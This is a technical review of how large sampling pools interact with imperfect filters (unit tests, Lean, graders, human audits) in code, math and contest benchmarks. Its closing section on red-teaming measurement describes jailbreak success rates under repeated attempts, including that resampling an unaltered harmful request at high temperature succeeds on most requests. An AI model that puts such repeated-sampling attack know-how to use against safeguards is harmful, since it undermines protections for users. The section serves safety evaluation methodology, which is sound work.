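Formal proofs are the strongest case for large pools. When Lean checks the candidates, selected accuracy equals coverage, so one valid proof among 10,000 attempts is enough, and the plateau seen with voting doesn't arise.

On the 130 Lean problems, Brown and colleagues found that both Llama-3 models, given enough attempts, proved more statements than GPT-4o did in one attempt each. With equal compute, the 8B model could make more attempts than the 70B model and always had higher coverage. On CodeContests, where checking is also automatic, the 70B model was almost always the better choice.

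Lean users can also run the same check that the benchmark uses, but people fixing software usually can't. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of issues for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the 29.6% is coverage, measured with the benchmark's own tests, which someone fixing a new issue wouldn't have.

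## Experiments with unit tests as the filter

Lean rejects every invalid proof, but programmers usually have only a few tests, and some wrong programs pass them. Counting those programs requires a second, more thorough set of tests that isn't used for filtering.

### Original tests as the filter, extended tests as the truth

Stroebl and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2026) ran this experiment on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python functions. The original unit tests leave many cases unchecked, so other researchers added more tests and published the extended versions as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues filtered candidates with the original tests and counted those that passed as correct only if they also passed the extended tests.

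Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, generated 1,000 per HumanEval+ task so that fewer tasks would have no passing program.

One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an older code-writing model, produced a program that returns the positive numbers rounded down to integers. It passes the original tests, which contain only integers, but fails the extended tests because they include decimals. Other incorrect programs that passed the original tests mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

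The extended tests are also imperfect because some tasks don't specify what to do with unusual inputs. On one such task, several programs failed because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list, though some users might accept either behaviour.

Stroebl and colleagues dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. In the remaining data, the filter accepts every correct program (a true accept rate of 1). They dropped another 28 MBPP tasks because every model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This was mainly due to a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers. That left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

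### Models that can't catch up with GPT-4o

Stroebl and colleagues estimated each model's precision ceiling and compared it with the model's accuracy on a single draw. Across several model families, the ceiling rose almost linearly with single-draw accuracy on both benchmarks, so weaker models also had lower ceilings.

For some weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited free sampling can't match it if the original tests are the only means of selection. A scorer or a vote among the survivors might still raise these models' accuracy, since the ceiling applies to picking the first survivor or a random one.

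Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks than on the full benchmarks. Improving the tests for these tasks, which make up less than half of each benchmark, would therefore remove much of the problem.

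The ceilings are least certain for the weakest models. If no program passes the tests on a task, precision cannot be estimated for that task. Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 draws each. Stroebl and colleagues calculated bounds by assuming either that all future survivors on those tasks would be correct or that all would be wrong, so the range is wide for a model with many such tasks.

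### The best number of attempts when wrong programs are costly

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a reward of 1, no submission 0, and a wrong submission a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task, submitted the first one to pass within n attempts, and averaged the reward over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. They deducted nothing for sampling.

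With no penalty, extra attempts can only help on average. With a penalty of 4, the best n was five or fewer for all four plotted models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Across the tested settings, the best n was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was best to submit nothing. A finite n can be best because the candidates that pass the filter only after many attempts come mostly from hard tasks.

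The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. The best n was therefore much higher for those models, especially when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. It may arise because the Code Llama and Command models' solve rates vary less sharply between tasks, which would make a late acceptance weaker evidence that a task is hard.

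GPT-4o's curves were nearly flat because it tended either to solve a task within the first few attempts or to keep failing.

The best value of n depends on the penalty, so these results don't provide a general limit. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate the penalty for any real use, but they suggest that it may be far above 1 for security-critical code and low enough elsewhere to justify more attempts.

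### Wrong survivors are also harder to read

Stroebl and colleagues also checked whether incorrect programs that pass the unit tests are less readable than correct ones. They asked models to follow one style rule at a time and drew 50 programs per HumanEval task for each rule. The rules covered two naming styles for variables, a limit on the length of lines and functions, and a comment for every line. The incorrect programs that passed broke the rules more often than the correct ones for every model and every rule.

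This is evidence against the equal-quality assumption, because style is visible before anyone knows whether a program is correct. Picking the most readable survivor still might not raise accuracy much. On hard tasks, models may write code that is both less readable and more often wrong. Style would then help to identify hard tasks but not to choose between two programs for the same task.

### A re-analysis and a new test on contest problems

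Iyengar used the same benchmarks to measure the false accept rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. He used the programs and test results that Stroebl and colleagues had released, which cover 17 models on HumanEval and ten on MBPP. His results for these benchmarks are therefore a re-analysis, not independent evidence.

On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by solve rate and by f gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 on MBPP.

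For the test on CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 distinct programs, taken from the solutions to 140 problems by three of the models in Brown and colleagues' release. The public tests were the filter, and a program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests. The more capable models again had higher false accept rates, although three models are too few to establish a trend. On most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few problems, many did.

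This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right. A weak model may misread the task or write code that crashes, and almost any test catches these errors. A strong model is more likely to handle the ordinary cases and fail only on an unusual input that the original tests leave out.

Faults in the extended tests could produce the same pattern. If a faulty extended test rejects every program for some task, every program counts as wrong, and f for that task is the rate at which the model's programs pass the original tests. A strong model with a 95% pass rate would have an f of 0.95, and a weak one with a 10% pass rate would have an f of 0.10, even if every accepted program were correct.

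This could especially affect the MBPP result. Iyengar lists 399 MBPP tasks, while Stroebl and colleagues kept 321. If his analysis includes the 28 tasks they dropped because no accepted program passed the extended tests, those tasks alone would make f rise with ability. They found no such tasks on HumanEval, so the trend there is more convincing, although tasks with ambiguous requirements could have a similar effect.

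### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

The two papers seem to contradict each other. Stroebl and colleagues find that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar finds that stronger models have a higher false positive rate, yet presents his result as a replication of theirs. The abstract of the earlier paper reports a strong correlation between accuracy and the "false positive rate" without giving its direction, so the two findings are easy to confuse.

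Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures f. The example below shows how one can rise while the other falls. It uses 1,000 programs from each of two invented models and a filter that accepts every correct program.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate p | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct programs, all accepted | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 800 | 100 |
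| Share of wrong programs that pass (f) | 5% | 30% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 40 | 30 |
| Share of survivors that are wrong | 17% | 3% |
| Precision | 83% | 97% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests six times as often as the weak model's, but it writes an eighth as many. It also writes more correct programs that pass, so wrong programs make up a smaller share of its passing total. Even if the tests accepted every wrong program from the strong model, its precision would be 90%, higher than the weak model's 83%.

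Stroebl and colleagues' measure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular model's submission, but predicting precision on a task with a different solve rate requires the false accept rate. A high false accept rate lowers precision most on hard tasks, where people draw many candidates.

Anyone who replaces the generating model should measure f again, because a filter tested on an older, weaker model's mistakes could look much stricter than it will be on the new model's. If the filter proves too lenient, the usual remedy is to write more tests, since a pass/fail test suite, unlike a reward model, has no cut-off to reset.

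The measurements cover only older models, from CodeGen-6B to GPT-4o, and mostly tasks that need just a short function. Stroebl and colleagues didn't check whether the models had seen the benchmarks during training. Such exposure could make them better at passing the original tests than at solving the tasks. These factors affect the ceiling's height but not whether it exists. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) describe HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, and much of the recent work on large pools uses programming contests instead.

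### Filtering and clustering in programming contests

AlphaCode filtered a very large pool of programs with example tests, then used clustering to choose among those that passed. Li and colleagues found that without these two steps, sampling more programs hardly raised the solve rate. Even when the pool contained a correct program, only a small share of candidates passed the example tests. With both steps, the solve rate was still far below what perfect selection would have achieved.

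Samadi and colleagues built a similar system, GenCluster, around the open model gpt-oss-120b and tested it on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The contest has six problems, each worth 100 points split among several subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. The system therefore has to choose 50 programs per problem from a much larger pool, rather than a single winner.

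GenCluster drew 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks and removed those that didn't compile. It ran the rest on 100 model-written inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then discarded groups that produced no output on some input, for instance because of a crash. To rank the remaining groups, it took one program from each and had the language model compare them two at a time. Each program went through ten comparisons with randomly chosen opponents, and the groups with the most wins supplied the first submissions.

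Samadi and colleagues applied several selection methods to the same pool:

| How the system chose the programs to submit | IOI 2025 score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| At random | 300 |
| Longest reasoning first | 277 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common in the pool | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each group | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoning program representing each group | 447 |

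The full method scored 147 points more than random selection, enough to pass the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Grouping programs and submitting first from the largest groups added nothing, and favouring common outputs added only 14 points. On problems this hard, correct programs are too rare to form the largest group. Most of the improvement came from comparing programs in the tournament.

Reasoning length was apparently a useful guide for choosing within groups of programs that behaved alike, but a poor one across the whole pool. Using the program with the longest reasoning to represent each group scored 40 points higher than using a random one, while submitting the programs with the longest reasoning overall scored lower than random selection. These results come from one pool of 5,000 programs per subtask on one contest, so the small differences in the table may not hold elsewhere.

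Increasing the pool 100-fold, from 50 to 5,000 programs per subtask, also raised GenCluster's score by 115 points, from 332 to 447. The gap between GenCluster's score and the score with unlimited submissions widened as the pool grew, because the system missed more of the good programs it had generated.

Generating 5,000 programs per subtask took about 7.3 billion tokens across the contest, and the selection tournament took another 7.3 billion. Running more than ten matches barely improved the score, which Samadi and colleagues suggest may reflect the limits of the model as a judge.

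### What selection added in 2026

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in up to five rounds. In each round, it generates 200 programs, groups similar ones and submits ten that differ from one another. The contest's grader returns the points for each subtask, and the model uses these results and some of the earlier programs to write the next 200.

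Their results on IOI 2025 show how much a limit of ten submissions lowers scores. The table gives average scores out of 600 for a small model, Nano-CC, and a large one, Ultra-CC.

| Programs submitted per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One, without selection | 291 | 304 |
| Ten chosen from 200 | 361 | 344 |
| All 200 | 461 | 505 |
| Fifty over five rounds, with feedback | 468 | 502 |

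Ultra-CC produced the better pool, but its ten selected programs scored lower than Nano-CC's. Ultra-CC's whole pool scored 201 points more than a single program, and the ten selected programs gained only 40 of those points. Submitting any ten programs instead of one would have gained some of those 40. The selection rule favours variety, which may produce more informative feedback for later rounds but doesn't give the best immediate score.

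After five rounds, each model roughly matched the score it got by submitting all 200 programs from a single pool. But it generated 1,000 programs per problem to do so, and the later ones depended on the grader's feedback, so the formulas for independent draws don't apply. Someone without an official grader couldn't use this method in the same way.

For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran an adapted version of Ultra-CC during the contest, under the contestants' time and submission limits but without official supervision. In the last round, they increased the pool from 200 to 1,000 programs and changed the selection step. The model wrote test inputs and a scoring script based on the subtasks. The system then ran every program that compiled and submitted the ten with the highest scores.

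The system scored 535.4 in the live run, above the best human score of 498.27. Five later runs of the standard pipeline averaged 521.7, about 14 points below the live result, but they ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, which includes it. The live run also used different training data and lower-precision arithmetic to speed up generation. A single run can't show whether the larger final pool and its new selection step raised the score.

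### Tests written by the model

People wrote the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, but a programmer who asks a model for new code often has no tests. Stroebl and colleagues expect systems to rely on model-written tests in that case and leave open how this would change their results. They warn that such tests could reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones, and that their quality could vary with the model that writes them.

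A unit test needs an input and the correct output. Writing a valid input is often easy, but finding the output may require solving the problem. GenCluster avoids this by using only generated inputs and comparing the programs' outputs with one another. This can reveal that two programs behave differently, but not which one is right.

Test inputs also need checking, since a correct program may fail on input that breaks the problem's rules. For each subtask, GenCluster has the model write 100 programs that generate inputs and 100 that check them. It keeps an input only if at least 75% of the checkers accept it.

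Adding inputs made the groups purer, so good and bad programs were less likely to end up together. It also split the pool into more, smaller groups, which gave the tournament more groups to rank. Samadi and colleagues counted a program as "good" if it matched the best score in the pool for its subtask, so a "good" program could still be wrong if the pool contained no full solution. Their purity measure therefore can't be converted into a false accept rate.

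They also acknowledge that the inputs may miss rare cases, which would leave correct and incorrect programs in the same group. Using one model to write both the programs and the tests could make this worse, because it may overlook the same unusual cases in both. More inputs from the same model would then help less than one would expect from their number.

OpenAI's o1-ioi, described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), draws 10,000 programs per subtask, groups them by their outputs on model-written inputs, and lowers a program's score if it fails the public tests or makes errors on the model-written inputs. Once the contest's grader has accepted a program for an easier subtask, the system can use that program's outputs as the correct answers, so no person has to write them. For a harder subtask that includes all the cases of the easier one, it discards any candidate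 whose outputs on those cases disagree.

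## Human audits of candidates that passed automated checks

Extended tests can expose incorrect candidates that passed the original checks, but they are automated too. Human reviewers can also catch reasoning that doesn't support its answer, or a patch that fixes a bug in a way the project wouldn't accept. Having people read the passing candidates one by one directly tests the assumption that they are equally good.

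### Mathematics solutions grouped by number of draws

*Mining or Synthesis?* audits accepted solutions, grouped by how many draws the model needed. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a script accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. In the first group of problems, exactly one of the first two solutions passed. In the second, the first two failed and at least one of the next two passed. In the third, the first four failed and at least one of the next four passed.

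Three reviewers with PhDs in mathematics re-marked 100 randomly chosen accepted solutions from each group. Each solution went to only one reviewer, who did not know which group it came from. Two language models also judged random samples of 1,000 accepted solutions per group. The table gives the share that each evaluator marked as wrong.

| Draws needed | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
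|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

These percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the automated checks, not false accept rates. With 100 solutions per group, chance could easily explain the rise from 28% to 35%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 28% to 49%. The first group leaves out problems on which both of the first two solutions passed, so the 28% doesn't apply to the easiest problems.

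Since the script had already matched the final answers, most of the faults must be in the reasoning. *Mining or Synthesis?* gives an example from another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was asked to find 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. In one of its 16 solutions, the model calculated 2.42, produced strings of unrelated words and then ended with 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places.

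As explained earlier, a solution that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong, because the problem is probably hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* proves this for problems on which only one of N draws passes. The proof assumes that the filter accepts every correct candidate, that f is the same for every problem and that, before any draws, all solve rates are equally likely. Under those assumptions the expected share of wrong survivors works out to

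Nf / (1 + Nf)

With f at 0.15, the formula gives 23% for two draws, 31–38% for three to four, and 43–55% for five to eight. These figures are close to what the experts found, but nobody measured f in this experiment, and choosing a value to fit three numbers is a weak test of the formula. Treating f as constant is also a simplification, since some answers are much easier to guess than others.

The audit is good evidence that candidates that passed the checks are not equally likely to be correct across different problems. It doesn't show that passing candidates on any one problem get worse as the pool grows, because the groups contain different problems.

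A second experiment in the paper varied the number of draws on training data in which the reference answer to 20% of the problems had been deliberately replaced with 0, so that the filter would accept only wrong solutions to those problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a match for the false answer in 4.3% of cases with two draws per problem and in 28.1% with 16.

### What the model judges missed

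Both model judges reported a rising share of wrong solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked only about a quarter as many wrong as the experts did, and the DeepSeek model about half as many. The prompt told the judges to fail lucky guesses and unjustified jumps, so a lenient prompt doesn't explain the difference. Someone who used either judge to audit a filter would think the filter was much stricter than it is. Using several judges may not help much, because the judges in Iyengar's data often accepted the same wrong answers.

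Stronger judges may do better. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs that people marked as valid or invalid. GPT-5 judged these proofs correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as human judges. But that figure includes obviously bad proofs, and flaws may be harder to find in solutions that reach the right answer.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

If a candidate passes the automated checks but its reasoning is faulty, whether it counts as wrong depends on how it will be used. Someone who needs only a number can use a correct answer however the model reached it, but a student learning the method or a developer training another model on the solutions also needs the reasoning to be correct.

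Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often automated answer checks and human review disagree as the pool grows. They drew up to 256 solutions per problem from general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics. They used 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 100 chosen at random from each of MATH-500 and a harder olympiad benchmark. A reward model picked a solution, a script checked its final answer, and human annotators read the reasoning step by step.

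The annotators looked for missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, and ignored slips that didn't matter. One solution to an AIME problem, generated by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, said it would derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but did none of these before stating the correct answer, 245. Another problem was to maximise an expression over all quadratics that stay between −1 and 1 on an interval. A Qwen model's solution assumed, without giving a reason, that the best quadratic takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at three chosen points, and got the right maximum.

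Accuracy generally rose with n under both standards, but a gap between them remained at every pool size. Larger pools therefore produced more sound solutions, though fewer than the automatic score indicated. The gap was wider on harder benchmarks and also depended on the kind of model. On AIME, a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model had a smaller share of faulty solutions among its right answers than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

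When Wang and colleagues counted only sound solutions, coverage (pass@n) fell more than best-of-n accuracy, and the gap between them shrank considerably. Part of the original gap therefore came from unsound solutions that reached the right answer. This supports the suspicion, based on earlier small samples of solutions from Llama and Pythia models, that a better verifier can't close the whole gap.

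Correct answers come from incorrect reasoning much less often on easy problems. In an early check, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 correct answers to GSM8K problems from Google's LaMDA and found only one that came from incorrect reasoning. The paper suggests that free-response questions are hard to answer correctly by coincidence. That holds for a single sample, but less well for the best of 256 samples on a problem the model can barely solve.

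Newer models than Wang and colleagues' still show the gap, but its size varies widely. On problems with a checkable final answer, *The Open Proof Corpus* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Passing a final-answer check is therefore stronger evidence of a valid proof for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for o3, so how much trust a passing candidate deserves can depend on which model produced it.

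In the same corpus, standard best-of-n selection raised the share of valid proofs from 26% to 36%, and ranking proofs against each other raised it to 47%. Proofs of the same statement therefore weren't all equally likely to be valid. These proofs hadn't first passed a filter, so the gain might be smaller among proofs that had.

### Patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

A software patch can pass automated tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on maintainers' reviews of patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, covering 95 of its 500 issues.

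The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, METR sent them every usable patch that had passed the tests, so nobody hand-picked examples. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed, but not who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches, chosen at random from the original fixes that the projects had merged.

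Maintainers would have merged only about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the automated checks. They also accepted 68% of the human patches, which shows how much merge decisions vary. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing patches.

The maintainers refused patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from it that didn't fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was fewer patches that failed the tests and more with poor code quality, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

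Only the last two reasons make a patch wrong in the sense used for the filter formulas. A verbose patch that ignores the project's conventions may still fix the bug, and the issue description may never have mentioned those conventions. The merge rate therefore doesn't measure precision. It does show that the patches that passed varied in quality, since some were ready to merge, some needed tidying and some didn't work.

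The result also doesn't show that these models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. Choosing among several passing patches might also help, especially if a scorer could recognise poor style. Stroebl and colleagues found poor style more often in incorrect candidates that passed the checks than in correct ones. But the maintainers saw at most one patch per model for each issue, so the review can't show how much a larger pool would help.

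### Tests that reject good patches

Filters also reject valid candidates, which an audit of only the candidates that passed can't detect. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. The 27 issues weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much larger number. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description on 59.4% of the problems:

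| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't require | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. A faulty test is one reason a capable model might keep failing. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of all 500, and the rate for the full benchmark is higher if any of the other 362 have faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

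One of the faulty tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A patch can solve the problem and still fail because it gives the function another name or doesn't need such a function. Another test covers three bugs, although the description mentions only one.

Such tests come close to the worst case described earlier, in which a filter rejects every correct candidate. For the get_annotation problem, the true accept rate is the probability that a correct patch uses the right name. Drawing more patches mainly gives the model more chances to guess that name.

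A model can also pass by remembering a name that the task description omits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. Candidates that pass on these tasks may well be correct, but passing is better evidence that the model had seen the solution than that it can solve similar problems.

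OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and five engineers reviewed each one. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so any faults the filter missed would add to the total.

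These faults can make a single benchmark reject good patches on some tasks and accept bad ones on others. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The agent review reported this problem on only 4.1%.

### Reviewer error and pool size

Reviewers also make mistakes. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), human judges in the Open Proof Corpus graded 90.4% of proofs correctly. On SWE-bench Pro, the problems the engineers found with a task overlapped with those the agents found in 74% of the cases OpenAI compared.

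Errors of this size wouldn't explain the experts' results on the grouped mathematics solutions. If the experts misjudged 9.6% of sound solutions and 9.6% of unsound ones, the true shares of wrong solutions would be about 23%, 31% and 49%, instead of the 28%, 35% and 49% they found. Random mistakes pull every figure towards 50%, so they would have hidden part of the rise. A reviewer who is too strict would inflate all three figures, and because only one expert read each solution, there was no second reading to reveal this.

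Standards differ even among people who agree that a solution is correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 questions listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, with experts evaluating the results. They classed 13 as addressed. Five solutions seemed to be new and the other eight were already in the literature, a difference that matters to a research mathematician but wouldn't affect a proof checker's result.

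Most of these audits didn't vary n. Wang and colleagues varied it on a fixed set of problems, but they measured the highest-scoring solution, so their results reflect both the quality of the survivors and the behaviour of the reward model. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, the number of draws rises with the difficulty of the problems. To isolate the effect of n, reviewers would have to read randomly chosen survivors from small and large pools for the same problems. If the draws are independent, theory predicts no difference between the two sets.

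## Repeated attempts in red-teaming measurements

Red-teamers also draw many replies to the same request, but to find out whether the model ever gives a harmful one. Their attack success rate at n is the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply in n attempts, which is coverage with harmful replies counted instead of correct ones. If a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63% in 100 independent attempts and 98% in 392, so the rate depends on n as well as on the model.

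### Rates with different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a comparison of attack methods can go wrong when n differs. They examine an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that its own was more effective. But the 0.89 came from 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked one for the judge, while the 0.31 came from a single reply per request. A fairer test would have given both methods 392 attempts per request.

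Strictly, the 0.89 is selected accuracy, because the judge assessed only one reply per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, letting the judge choose among all the replies raised the success rate only modestly.

They also separated the effects of sampling settings and repetition by drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised its probability on others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and even a small probability per attempt can make at least one success in 49 likely. As with solve rates, the average for one attempt doesn't determine the rate at a larger n.

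Repeating an unaltered request can score nearly as high as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best one reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain. Researchers should credit a new method for its success only if it beats repeated sampling at the same n.

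### How judge errors accumulate

The judge in a red-teaming test is a filter that accepts harmful replies, so t is the chance that it flags a harmful reply and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for one attempt is the total chance of acceptance derived earlier, with h, the true share of harmful replies, in place of the solve rate:

expected reported rate = t × h + f × (1 − h)

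Two equally safe models can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both, because it can make different errors on each. In one of their examples, both models give harmful replies half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for one model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. The problem also occurs in practice. An earlier study found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

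Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. For one request, if the judge's errors are independent between replies, the formula becomes

expected reported rate at n = 1 − (1 − t × h − f × (1 − h))^n

Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. The reported success rate is 1% with one attempt and 63% with 100. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the replies from another model that is just as safe, that model's reported rate at 100 attempts would be 10%. A 0.9-point difference in the judge's error rate would therefore make the reported rates of two equally safe models differ by more than 50 points.

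The 63% figure assumes that the errors are spread evenly across requests. If the judge instead flagged every reply to 1% of the requests and no reply to the others, it would report 1% at any n. Correcting a result at n = 100 therefore requires checking whether the errors recur on the same requests, as well as measuring the average error rate.

Harmful replies that the judge misses matter less as n grows, because more attempts give more chances to detect one. If 5% of a model's replies are harmful and the judge misses half of them but raises no false alarms, the measured chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts is 92%, while the true chance is 99%.

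One remedy is to judge every apparent success again, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did for attacks on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the example with a perfectly safe model, a second judge with an independent 1% error rate would cut the reported figure at 100 attempts from 63% to 1%, though it would help less if both judges made the same mistakes. Rechecking only the first flagged reply to each request isn't enough, because a false alarm could hide a real failure later in the pool. Submitting the first accepted candidate has the same weakness, which leads to the precision ceiling.

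### Predicting success at 1,000 attempts

Testing every request 1,000 times takes a lot of compute. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from 100 attempts per request with a method called SABER. Like Kazdan and colleagues, they fit a beta distribution to the number of successes on each request. They then use the power law derived earlier to scale down the measured miss rate:

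predicted miss rate at N = miss rate at n × (n/N)^α

The miss rate is the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. If it is 40% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted miss rate after 1,000 attempts is 16%, so the attack success rate rises from 60% to 84%. The success rate rises faster when α is larger, although the paper mistakenly reverses this relationship in one passage.

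Feng and colleagues compared SABER with a simpler method that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. The simpler method therefore assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts can never succeed, so its predictions tend to be too low. They tested both methods with 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. In one combination, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 75.2%, while SABER predicted 74.3% and the simpler method predicted 63.4%.

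The paper gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract but 1.25 in the introduction. The abstract is correct, since the 12 individual results average 1.66. The simpler method's average error is 12.04. Another passage gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the simpler method at the same numbers of attempts. On either pair of figures, SABER's error is at least five times smaller. Its worst prediction was six points too low.

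SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that three of the combinations would reach a 95% success rate after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

These predictions matter because the ranking of attack methods can change as n grows. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the higher success rate on a single attempt had fallen behind another method by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 75%, compared with 93% for the other method. A method that often succeeds on a few requests can have the higher rate at n = 1 but fall behind one that occasionally succeeds on many requests as n grows. Ranking attacks or defences by single-attempt success rates could therefore favour the wrong one.

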